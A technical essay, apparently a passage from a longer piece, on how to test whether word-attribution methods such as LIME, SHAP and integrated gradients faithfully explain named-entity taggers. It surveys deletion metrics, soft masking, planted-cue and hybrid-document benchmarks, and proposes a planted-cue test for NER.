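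Anyone comparing numbers across papers should first check whether higher or lower scores are better. Counting label changes has some appeal for NER because an evaluator can check whether the model still predicts the exact triple (1, 2, PER). But this method ignores changes in confidence that leave the label the same, so falls from 0.98 to 0.55 and from 0.98 to 0.97 both count as no change.

### How large a fall is large

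A comprehensiveness of 0.2 means little by itself, because some models lose confidence at the slightest damage and others hardly react. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report the same metrics for random scores, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset | LIME: comprehensiveness | Random | LIME: sufficiency | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |
| Film reviews | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
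| Clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.128 | −0.026 |

LIME clearly beats the random baseline on the first two datasets. On the clinical trials, removing LIME's top words has almost no effect, but that model performed poorly, with an F1 of 0.429. Perhaps there was little reliable evidence to find with any explanation method.

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found that a large language model's prediction often stayed the same as more words were removed, which worsened the scores of every explanation method. The predictions of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and smaller transformer, changed much more gradually. A poor score may therefore be due more to the model than to the explanation.

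Normalising helps with this. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use versions that divide by the fall on an empty input, one in which every embedding is zero. Writing p(0) for the target score on that input, and assuming that it is lower than p(x), their definitions amount to

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without r)) / (p(x) − p(0))

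normalised sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r alone)) / (p(x) − p(0))

Higher is now better for both scores. If the "neither" probability of 0.10 serves as p(0), the name scores 0.08/0.88 = 0.09 on the first and 1 − 0.03/0.88 = 0.97 on the second. The max(0, …) sets negative values to zero, so a rationale whose removal raised the probability scores the same as one whose removal did nothing. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) instead divides each score by that of a random attribution, so anything above 1 is better than random.

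A model's confidence can't replace the faithfulness test, because a tagger may give PER a probability of 0.99 and still have a misleading heat map. Brom and Weigang correlated the probability of each decision with the faithfulness of its explanation, and the correlation never exceeded 0.38 in absolute value.

A good average score does not guarantee good explanations for every group of inputs. In *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues tested six attribution methods on five language models. Most of their experiments used pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she". All six methods could show significant differences between male and female sentences on every metric, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the differences persisted in models trained only on unbiased data. An evaluation of an entity tagger should at least break scores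 down by entity type and, for a system that removes patient names, by kind of name.

### What changes when the output is an entity

In a film review, an evaluator can delete a word or replace it with a placeholder. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) uses both methods as baselines, with a symbol for an unknown word as the placeholder. In NER, the evaluator can't delete the name itself, because the tagger scores each word position. Deleting "Nicholas Romanov" from "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917" removes the two positions whose PER scores the evaluator needs. The evaluator has to replace each word of the name with a placeholder so that the tagger still scores both positions.

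A mask also leaves some information behind. Two masks at the start of the sentence show that a two-word span was there, so the 0.90 for "context only" reflects the context plus the name's position and length. If the software inserts one mask per word piece, the number of pieces is visible too. The evaluator can delete context words instead, as long as they track where the name moves. But if they delete the context and mask the name, the scores of 0.08 and 0.03 would no longer be comparable, because they would come from different operations.

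In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) masked words in place, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They measured the model's performance on the whole test set at each step and compared the area under the resulting curve with the area for random scores. This design transfers easily to NER, where the performance measure could be entity F1.

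Name words can also dominate the ranking. If the top two words are always "Nicholas" and "Romanov", every attribution method gets the same comprehensiveness at k = 2, however badly it ranks the context. The context words therefore need a separate test, which can be run with the name visible or masked. With the name visible, masking the whole context lowers the probability by only 0.03, so good and bad rankings of the context get similar scores. With the name masked throughout, masking the context lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10. This makes the test much more sensitive, but it now measures how the tagger decides when the name is hidden. I would use this version to find out whether a tagger has learned that people abdicate, and the version with the name visible to explain why it tagged "Romanov" as it did in this sentence.

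*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) found that AOPC scores rise with the number of words changed, so a random baseline with a longer span has an unfair advantage over a shorter explanation. *Varied Explanations* (possibly a short title) fixes the number of distinct tokens each method may change.

Baselines for an entity should use blocks of consecutive words of the same length as the name, because the words in a name are consecutive. The running sentence has only four two-word blocks outside the name, so an evaluator can test all four instead of sampling. Random baselines are also harder to beat in short sentences. Two words drawn at random from seven include at least one word of the name 52% of the time, so even a good attribution may beat random by only a modest margin.

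Finally, a word's scores for the entity's boundary and type can differ widely. Suppose masking "Nicholas" makes the tagger start the entity at "Romanov". The whole-span probability of PER might fall from 0.90 to 0.25, while the probability of PER among the entity types falls only from 0.99 to 0.96. "Nicholas" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.65 for the whole span and 0.03 for the type. Both figures are correct, but an evaluation that reports only one of them will mislead some readers.

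### The objection that masked sentences are unnatural

If the probability of PER falls when two masks replace the name, the tagger may have lost evidence, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted its prediction. A model trained on news has seen few sentences with missing words. Sufficiency tests are especially prone to this problem because they hide most of the input. Zhao and Aletras argue that a model is unlikely to process a corrupted sentence by the same reasoning as the original. If so, the test doesn't measure how the model used the words in the original sentence. One solution is to retrain the model without the words, but this tests a new model. Other solutions keep the model and change how the input is perturbed.

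Zhao and Aletras propose soft masking, which removes part of each word's embedding in proportion to its attribution score. For a word with embedding xᵢ and a score aᵢ between 0 and 1, the altered embedding is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each element of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise

Soft sufficiency keeps each number in a word's embedding with probability q = aᵢ, the word's importance score, while soft comprehensiveness uses q = 1 − aᵢ. If "abdicated" has a score of 0.75 and an embedding of 768 numbers, soft sufficiency keeps about 576 of them and soft comprehensiveness keeps about 192. The normalised formulas then apply as before, and higher values are better for both. Soft masking needs no choice of k, and it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

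Zhao and Aletras measured how often each metric rated a real attribution as more faithful than a random one, across four classification datasets and five attribution methods. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, against 39.4% for the ordinary version. The figures for sufficiency were 46.2% and 34.9%. Soft masking improves both metrics, but choosing at random would give 50% if there were no ties. Either these metrics are weak, or the attributions were often no more faithful than random scores, and the experiment can't show which. The two versions of comprehensiveness also gave conflicting results for DeepLIFT, a relative of integrated gradients, which ranked as the most faithful method under the soft version and one of the least faithful under the ordinary one.

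Huang and Chan found another problem, using a variant that keeps or drops each word's whole embedding. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more words, which improves its soft sufficiency score without making it more faithful. On film reviews with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and plain gradients kept about 20. Random scores also did better on soft sufficiency, with 0.132 compared with 0.087 to 0.089 for the other three methods.

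Their remedy is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. Take two words to which one method gives 0.81 and 0.09, and another gives 0.60 and 0.60. The first keeps 0.9 words on average and the second 1.2. With π = 0.6, the first method needs α = 0.5, which turns its scores into 0.90 and 0.30, so now both keep 1.2. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

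When the amount of information was equalised, all eight attribution methods beat random on average sufficiency for the Llama model, with areas of 0.459 to 0.505 compared with 0.427 for random. Three of the eight still fell below random on comprehensiveness. Most methods gained an advantage only when more than half of the information remained. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the attributions put the top words in the wrong order. Equalising the information makes comparisons between methods fairer, but they acknowledge that the altered embeddings may still differ from those of real text.

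Replacing hidden words with fluent substitutes makes the altered text more natural. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) uses a language model to sample likely substitutes for the hidden word, so that the classifier always receives a plausible sentence. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to LIME. For each explanation, a large language model writes 20 variants of the text, keeping some words unchanged and replacing the others. The replacements are chosen to preserve the predicted label in half of the variants and to change it in the other half.

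Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three datasets. They measured how well each method ranked the words that people had marked as evidence, where 0.5 is chance:

| Dataset | LIME | LIME-LLM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.510 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| Hate speech | 0.336 | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 | 0.540 |

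The method's large gains over LIME are gains in plausibility. The language model is also given the target label, and the method tends to mask words that already look important, so the result may partly reflect what the language model has learned to associate with hateful or ungrammatical sentences. Mihaila and colleagues have not tested the method on structured outputs such as entities.

In NER, fluent replacement can understate a word's importance because the substitute can carry the same evidence. Given "Nicholas Romanov … the throne in 1917", a language model will probably suggest "renounced", "lost" or "claimed", all of which still indicate that the subject is a person. The PER probability then barely changes, even if the tagger relied heavily on the verb. Masking can also mislead, since it makes the input unusual and so can overstate the word's importance. Comparing results from both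 methods gives a rough idea of how much the conclusion depends on the perturbation.

### Evidence from NER

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency results for NER are scarce, and searches of arXiv found none. Li and colleagues judged LIME and SHAP by stability and boundary weight instead, but they cite a framework by Tuan-Nguyen and colleagues that includes faithfulness among its criteria and uses masking on biomedical entities.

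The closest experiment with detailed numbers is in *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, where Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues used attributions to make a BERT tagger fail rather than to test faithfulness. They ranked the words with integrated gradients and replaced the top one, two or three. They replaced names with others from the same category in Wikidata, a public knowledge base, so Manchester United might become Real Madrid. A language model supplied the replacements for context words. The attack succeeded if the tagger then got at least one entity in the sentence wrong.

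| Most words replaced | Share of words changed | Successful attacks | F1 afterwards (98% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 36% | 82% |
| 2 | 13% | 45% | 81% |
| 3 | 22% | 54% | 79% |

These results are for CoNLL-2003. BERT-Attack, an existing method, also changed 22% of the words but succeeded only 44% of the time. At first sight this is good evidence that the attributions found the words that mattered.

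The random control weakens that reading considerably. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, the success rate was 5 points lower on CoNLL-2003 and 10 points lower on OntoNotes, a larger dataset with 18 entity types. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the replacements, and choosing words by attribution added a little.

Before computing the attributions, Jin and colleagues altered the embeddings of the name words to make them independent of the context, a step they call disentanglement. Without it, the success rate fell from 36% to 25%. If the random control also refers to the one-word attack, random choice succeeded about 31% of the time and so did better than integrated gradients on the tagger's ordinary embeddings, which are what a developer would normally examine.

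The ranking may also overstate how much the tagger depends on context. On OntoNotes without disentanglement, context words made up 96.1% of the top-ranked words, compared with 91.1% of all words. On CoNLL-2003, the figures were 98.9% and 83.2%. Yet replacing up to three context words on OntoNotes lowered F1 from 90.3% to 79.6%, while replacing up to three name words lowered it to 51.1%. If the tagger depended mostly on context, we would expect replacing context words to lower F1 more. The two kinds of replacement aren't fully comparable, because a replacement name may be rare or have a different length, whereas a replacement context word may mean much the same as the original.

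An attack is also a one-sided test of faithfulness. If changing "matches" to "games" causes a wrong tag, the tagger was sensitive to that word, but a tag that stays correct when Manchester United is changed to Real Madrid shows very little, since the new name carries the same kind of evidence. The attack counts as successful if any entity in the sentence is tagged wrongly, so the results don't show whether the chosen words mattered to the particular entity a user wanted explained.

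## Checking attributions against evidence known in advance

Deletion tests judge an attribution by how the tagger's output changes when words are removed from the sentence. Another approach is to establish which words the tagger uses, then check whether the attribution highlights them. This is hard in a sentence like "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917", because the name and the verb both indicate a person and the tagger could be using either. It is fairly easy to show that a model could have used a piece of evidence, but showing that it must have used it requires a specially built dataset or an intervention on the model.

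### Models that see only the name or only the context

Agarwal and colleagues measured how well models recognize entities from the word alone and from its context alone. They compared these restricted-input models with a full BiLSTM-CRF, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and passes its scores to a CRF. The word-only model was a logistic regression on the pretrained vector of a single word. The context-only model combined the forward network's state just before the word with the backward network's state just after it, which leaves out the word itself.

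They trained on CoNLL-2003 and on MUC-6, an older news dataset, and also tested the CoNLL systems on Wikipedia text. The figures are F1 scores computed per word.

| System | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Lookup table of training words | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| Word only | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| Context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| Full BERT | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
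| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

On CoNLL-2003, a table that gives each word its most frequent training tag beats a neural network that reads the whole context. The table has an advantage on this dataset because 65% of the entity words in the test set also occur in the training set. The overlap is 42% for the Wikipedia text.

To get the context-only figure for BERT, Agarwal and colleagues used the full tagger instead of training a separate model. They hid one word at a time by replacing it with a reserved token that the tagger had never seen in fine-tuning. Its precision on CoNLL-2003 was only 43.1, so it marked many ordinary words as entities. Some of these errors may be due to the unfamiliar token rather than to uninformative context.

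To see what a model relies on when it has both kinds of evidence, they built a gated system, which combines a word vector x_w and a context vector x_c as

x = g_w x_w + g_c x_c

The network computes the gates g_w and g_c, which lie between 0 and 1, separately for each word in the sentence. Their average values on CoNLL-2003 were:

| | Context gate | Word gate |
|---|---|---|
| Entity, correct tag | 0.906 | 0.831 |
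| Entity, wrong tag | 0.906 | 0.651 |
| Non-entity, correct tag | 0.613 | 0.897 |
| Non-entity, wrong tag | 0.900 | 0.613 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that word identity drives performance, because the word gate is the only one that differs between correctly and incorrectly tagged entities. But gate values are themselves attributions that need checking, and here they are weak evidence. For entities, the context gate is higher than the word gate. A gate's size also doesn't measure its input's contribution, since a small gate on a long vector can add more than a large gate on a short one. An unfamiliar name might also cause both the lower word gate and the error.

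Some of the context evidence is specific to one dataset. In MUC-6, an honorific such as "Mr." precedes 35% of the people. In CoNLL-2003, 32% of the organisations in the test set occur in sports scores such as "France 0 Italy 1", which don't appear in the Wikipedia or MUC-6 data. A faithful heat map for "France" in a score line may therefore put a lot of weight on the digits, and a reader who didn't know the dataset would probably dismiss that as noise.

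### What people can infer from the context

Agarwal and colleagues also tested how well people could infer a word's entity type from context alone. Three annotators saw each sentence with one word hidden and chose between the four entity types and "not an entity". For 20 words that the context-only BiLSTM had tagged correctly, the majority answer was right 17 times. For 200 words that it had tagged incorrectly, the majority answer was right in 23.5% of cases and wrong in 55.5%, and there was no majority in 21%. In one sentence, about a brawl between students and "restaurant owners in …", people expected a place, but the hidden word was "October".

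These percentages show that context is often misleading. When people saw the same 200 words without their sentences, they labelled 132 correctly. The percentages don't show how often people can infer a type in general, because the 200 words were all ones that a context-only model had got wrong.

BERT's errors followed a different pattern from people's. With the word hidden, it was right on 66% of the cases people had solved and 49% of those they hadn't. When it was right and people weren't, it had presumably used something in the context that the annotators did not notice or did not regard as evidence, so a faithful attribution for such a case could look implausible.

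For a CoNLL-trained tagger of this generation, one would expect attributions to favour the name on average, with context counting for more in score lines. But in the attack by Jin and colleagues, almost all the words that integrated gradients ranked highest were context words. This mismatch is a reason to distrust those scores, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because an average over a dataset doesn't determine how a particular model handled a particular sentence.

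### Why a second model can't settle the question

A context-only model has to learn which surrounding words indicate an entity's type. A tagger trained on whole sentences may never learn that "abdicated" indicates a person, because it can tag "Nicholas Romanov" correctly from the name alone. If both models tag the sentence correctly, we know that the context contained enough evidence for the tag, but not that the original tagger used it.

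Experiments by Agarwal and colleagues show how much two models can differ even when both see only the context. Context-only BERT was right on 71.5% of 200 examples that the context-only BiLSTM had got right, and on 53% of 200 that it had got wrong. Always choosing the correct model when the two disagreed would give an F1 of 83.7 on CoNLL-2003, compared with 59.8 and 51.6 for the models separately. If these two models use context so differently, neither can reliably show how a third would use it.

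Work on name memorisation has a similar problem. *A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition* (2023) found that BERT's recall on requests for music was much higher for names seen in training than for unseen names, but still quite high for the unseen ones. The study takes this as a sign that BERT also relies on context. But an unseen name can still have the typical form of a name. *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (2020) erased the regular patterns in names and found that accuracy fell most on names absent from the training data. Good recall on unseen names may therefore come from their form, which is evidence from the name itself rather than from its context.

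Zhan and colleagues tested memorisation in large language models by replacing labels such as LOC with arbitrary letters. Average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, and they conclude that the models don't rely on memorised pairs of entities and labels. But the experiment changed only the labels, not the names. A model that has memorised that Paris is a city can still use that knowledge once it learns from the training examples that locations are now labelled C. Their error analysis also suggests some reliance on memorised names. A fine-tuned Llama model tagged "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, though the dataset's guidelines call for the miscellaneous type. Zhan and colleagues attribute this error to what the model learned about the name in pretraining. Replacing the names would test memorisation more directly.

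### Planting a cue that the model has to use

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) get around the problem by altering the data before training. They labelled 12,000 beer reviews "positive" or "negative" at random, so nothing in the original wording predicted the label. Then they changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A classifier trained on the result was over 97% accurate, which it could only achieve by using the articles.

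Randomising the labels is essential. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier benchmark in which pictures of dogs and birds had different backgrounds. They found that a model trained on it could do well using the background alone, the animal alone, or both. An accurate model therefore did not have to use the background, although the benchmark's designers had assumed that it must.

More generally, suppose there are two labels, and each review keeps its original label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one. A model that ignores the planted cue then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). On a small test set it can exceed this bound by chance, with a probability given by the binomial distribution. With r = 0.5 and 100 test reviews, such a model gets at least 60 right about 3% of the time, and at least 95 right practically never.

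If r is higher than 0.5, an accurate model still has to use the cue, but it may use the original wording as well. Let r = 0.8 and suppose that the model is perfect. Its accuracy is 0.5 with neither kind of evidence, 1 with the cue alone, at most 0.8 with the wording alone, and 1 with both. The Shapley values for accuracy are then

- cue: ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35
- wording: ½ [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

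so the cue should get at least 70% of the credit. At r = 0.5 it should get all of it.

A model can also use the absence of a cue. If only positive reviews carried a special word, a model could recognise negative reviews by the lack of it, and those reviews would contain no word to which the prediction could correctly be attributed. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to every part of the input that the cue for either class could have changed. The articles suit this well because both classes contain them.

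Attention failed the test almost completely. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. In a harder version of the test, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were decoys. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, and the decoys received about 12.6%.

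Rationale models, in which a selector picks out some words and a classifier sees only those words, did better. In the simple version, their selections contained nearly as many articles as the selection rate allowed, except for one variant at its lowest rate. With decoys present, they sometimes chose a decoy and missed a real cue, more often when the selector was trained by reinforcement learning. Such a selection contains enough information for the right answer but misleads a reader about which words mattered.

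Zhou and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME only on images. SHAP did best of the five methods, but when the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave that area an average of 69% of the credit instead of nearly all of it. The methods often found a watermark more easily than the lack of one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for features inside a language model. In 100 pairs of texts that differed by a small edit, SHAP located inserted features fairly well, scoring 0.79 where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.52 for removed features. The edits are a weaker reference than a planted cue because the measured output moved in the expected direction in only 77% of the removals and 70% of the insertions.

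### How the details of a method change the result

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, keep the original data, with its true labels, and add 20% more examples in which a planted cue determines the label. The trained model is then closer to a real one, since it still has to do the ordinary task. They used film reviews of two lengths and online comments labelled for toxicity, and planted three kinds of cue:

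- a single invented word that gives away the label
- an invented word that counts only if another special word is also present
- two invented words whose order gives away the label

For the two-word cues, they also inserted single cue words into ordinary examples, where the words meant nothing. This stops the model from treating any text with a strange word as a special case.

Before testing any attribution, they checked that each model had learned its cue. On new examples where only the cue predicted the label, the models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell by 0.6 points or less on average. They then measured precision, the share of the cue's words found among the k words with the highest attribution scores, where k is the number of words in the cue. The ranges below cover all the datasets and, for two-word cues,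 both kinds of cue.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
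| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

(The figures for integrated gradients use logits and a baseline of mask tokens for BERT or unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies with unknown-word tokens. The second row uses logits for BERT.)

The first two rows come from the same gradients. A gradient is a vector with one number per embedding dimension, which must be reduced to a single score for the word. Using the vector's length finds BERT's cues nearly every time. Averaging its elements misses most of the cues because positive and negative values cancel. However, the length does poorly on two-word cues in an LSTM, with a precision of about 0.5, which is what a method gets if it finds only one of the two words.

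Integrated gradients is just as sensitive to its settings. For a one-word cue in long film reviews, replacing the mask baseline with padding cut its precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.28. For a one-word cue in the toxicity data, explaining the probability instead of the logit cut precision from 0.69 to 0.28. The claim that integrated gradients is faithful therefore means little without the model, the baseline and the target score. Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

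### Joining texts whose labels are known

Joining several texts is another way to know where the evidence is. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled sentences from posts in 20 newsgroups and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If the model classifies a hybrid document as "electronics", the word with the highest attribution score should come from an electronics post.

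They argue that human annotation would be a poor substitute because people mark what they would use themselves. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in their data, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a model has probably learned it as a sign of electronics. One attribution method highlighted the name, but the human annotator did not. The same objection applies to human-marked entity triggers.

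The best method on the newsgroups was LIMSSE, their variant of LIME, which learns word scores from fragments of up to six words. Its best versions were right 83% to 90% of the time, compared with about 20% for a random word. Gradient length did little better than random on an LSTM, at about 25%.

Their agreement test uses real, unaltered sentences. A model reads everything before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", the evidence for a plural verb is "children". Those versions of LIMSSE ranked the subject highest in 62% to 67% of correct predictions, no better than always choosing the word just before the verb. LIMSSE fails because its fragments are often too short to contain the dependency between subject and verb. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network in proportion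 to each unit's contribution, scored 86% to 91%, and DeepLIFT scored about the same. In NER, a fragment method could likewise find "CEO of" next to a company name and miss a decisive verb at the other end of the sentence.

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to evidence against a label. Each mosaic takes half its sentences from the target class and half from other classes, using only sentences that the model labels correctly. Positive scores should fall on the target sentences and negative scores on the others. The TextFocus score is the share of total absolute attribution, adjusted for sentence length, that has the expected sign. If a target sentence gets +0.6 and −0.1, and an equally long sentence from another class gets +0.1 and −0.2, the score is (0.6 + 0.2)/1.0 = 0.8.

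On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average scores were:

| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP, gradient, gradient × input | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

As a check, Mariotti and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model with random weights, and the score fell from 0.91 to 0.51.

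These results seem to contradict the other studies, but the tests measure different things. Integrated gradients is excellent here but was mediocre at finding two-word cues in BERT. DeepLIFT is at chance here but was among the most consistent methods for Poerner and colleagues, who used recurrent and convolutional networks. A mosaic score counts attribution anywhere in the right sentence if it has the right sign, whereas a planted cue requires the exact word. The length of a gradient, the best method for BERT's planted cues, has no sign, so it could never earn the part of the TextFocus score given for evidence against a label. The plain gradient does badly in both studies when its elements are averaged.

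Hybrid documents and mosaics also provide weaker ground truth than planted cues. For example, a positive review can contain a complaint, and "few" in "few if any events in history are" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb even though the subject is "events". These exceptions matter less for comparing methods than for judging whether a score of 0.85 is good.

For NER, an evaluator could join two unrelated sentences and check that the attribution for an entity falls within its own sentence. An attribution map that highlights only the name would pass this test, so the evaluator should count only the context words around the name.

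### A planted-cue test for NER

None of these studies tests an entity tagger, but a planted cue can be adapted to one. For example, "zorp" could be the cue for a location and "vask" the cue for an organisation.

1. Copy enough training sentences with a location or an organisation to enlarge the dataset by 20%. In each copy, replace the name with an invented one that occurs nowhere else, such as "Teldar", and toss a coin to decide whether its type is LOC or ORG.
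2. Insert the matching cue directly before the name. "The flight to zorp Teldar leaves in two hours" contains a location, and "The flight to vask Teldar leaves in two hours" an organisation.
3. Scatter both cue words before ordinary words in other sentences, tagged O, so that they don't signal an entity by themselves. In some of the altered sentences, also put the wrong cue well away from the name as a decoy.
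4. Train one tagger on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
5. Check that the new tagger has learned the cue, as described below.
6. Compute attributions for new altered sentences and record how often the real cue ranks first and how often a decoy outranks it.

The coin toss and the invented names remove the usual clues to an entity's type. Without them, the tagger could label "zorp Paris" correctly by recognising Paris, so a correct label would not show that it had used "zorp". The words "the flight to" still suggest a location, but in the altered sentences that is wrong half the time.

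The check in step 5 has four parts. On ordinary sentences, the two taggers should have nearly the same F1. On altered sentences, the new tagger should get the type right almost every time. The tagger trained on the original data should be right about half the time when it marks the name as a location or an organisation. Swapping "zorp" for "vask" in a test sentence should change the type from LOC to ORG. The evaluator can use this last part to check the cue in each sentence and drop any sentence where the swap has no effect.

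The target score should be the contrast between LOC and ORG, because the cue determines the entity's type but not its boundaries. Suppose that the tagger gives "Teldar" a probability of 0.96 for LOC, 0.02 for ORG and 0.02 for O. Masking the cue, "zorp", changes these to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Masking the name changes them to 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39, because the tagger then has less evidence that there is an entity at all. The probability of LOC falls by 0.49 when the cue is masked and by 0.36 when the name is masked, so an attribution for that probability is correct to credit the name as well. The ratio of LOC to ORG falls from 48 to 1 when the cue is masked, but rises slightly, to 60, when the name is masked. It is therefore fair to demand that nearly all the credit go to the cue only when the target is the contrast.

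In a nine-word sentence like this one, a random ranking puts the cue first 11% of the time. An evaluator should also try longer sentences, two-word cues and several training runs, because Bastings and colleagues' results changed with sentence length and the kind of cue.

A companion dataset could put the cue inside the name, for instance by ending invented locations in "-quil" and invented organisations in "-mond". The correct attribution then shifts from the context to the name, while the rest of the task stays much the same. A method whose scores don't shift in the same way should not be used to decide whether a real tagger relies on names or context. The companion dataset would also expose errors in combining scores for word pieces, because the tokenizer may split the ending from the rest of the name. Putting both cues in the same sentence is less useful because they are redundant, so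 there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

### Using a mechanism established by intervention

Testing attributions with planted cues requires training a new model. For a few behaviours of existing models, researchers have already worked out part of the mechanism by changing activations inside the network. Attributions for those behaviours should agree with their findings.

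*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses a well-studied example in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Alice". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads by path patching, which replaces the signal on one internal connection with its value from a different prompt and measures the effect on the output. Some of these heads read the second "Bob" and suppress that name as an answer.

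An attribution for the answer "Bob" should therefore give little credit to the second "Bob". It needn't be negative, because a name in the text also makes the model more likely to copy it. To separate copying from suppression, Chen and colleagues ran the attributions on control prompts with three different names. These give two reference values, the credit that a name in the same position gets for predicting itself (copying) and the credit it gets for predicting an unrelated name (position alone). Their results fit the score

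E = (copying − repeated name) / (copying − position)

where "repeated name" is the credit to the second "Bob" for the answer "Bob". E is 0 if the repeated name gets as much credit as ordinary copying would give it, and 1 if suppression cancels the copying entirely. The credits below are percentages of the total positive credit, averaged over 100 prompts.

| Method | Copying | Repeated name | Position | E |
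|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 1.09 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | 2.1 | −4.3 | 0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Information Flow Routes | 7.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 | undefined |

UNPACK, Chen and colleagues' own method, traces credit back through the network's components. AttnLRP and CP-LRP are versions of LRP for transformers, and Information Flow Routes tracks the size of the signals between components. All four give the repeated name less credit than copying would give it, as the known mechanism implies. Chen and colleagues do not claim that a higher E means a better method, because the interventions showed that suppression happens but not how much it should reduce the name's credit.

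The result for Information Flow Routes is the most useful one for NER. Its copying and position values are identical because its scores do not depend on the answer being explained. Yet in a deletion test by Chen and colleagues, it scored 0.084, against 0.085 for the best method. So a method can be very good at finding influential words and still be unable to explain why a tagger chose PER over ORG, since it would return the same map for both.

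An advantage of the suppression mechanism is that GPT-2 learned it from ordinary text, without anyone planting it. But the interventions cover only one narrow sentence pattern. They also measure the effect of changing a connection, whereas an attribution may measure how much a component contributed to the original computation. Chen and colleagues found that these two measures can differ. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained a repeated name. To apply the same approach to a tagger, somebody would first have to establish how it recognises, for example, a person before "abdicated".

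### From artificial cues to natural evidence

A method that finds a planted cue may not find a natural one. A planted cue, such as "zorp", is usually one or two strange words that determine the label every time. "Abdicated" is an ordinary word that makes a person very likely, in a sentence where the name already suggests a person. Success may not transfer even between planted cues. On LSTMs, gradient × input found the one-word cue every time in long film reviews, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the cue needed a second word.

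Failure is more informative than success, because if a method misses the only evidence a model could have used, there is little reason to trust it where the evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a dry run, testing the chosen method on a model guaranteed to use a known feature before applying it to the real one. The dry run still uses a different model, so it is best to keep the architecture, training procedure and attribution settings the same.

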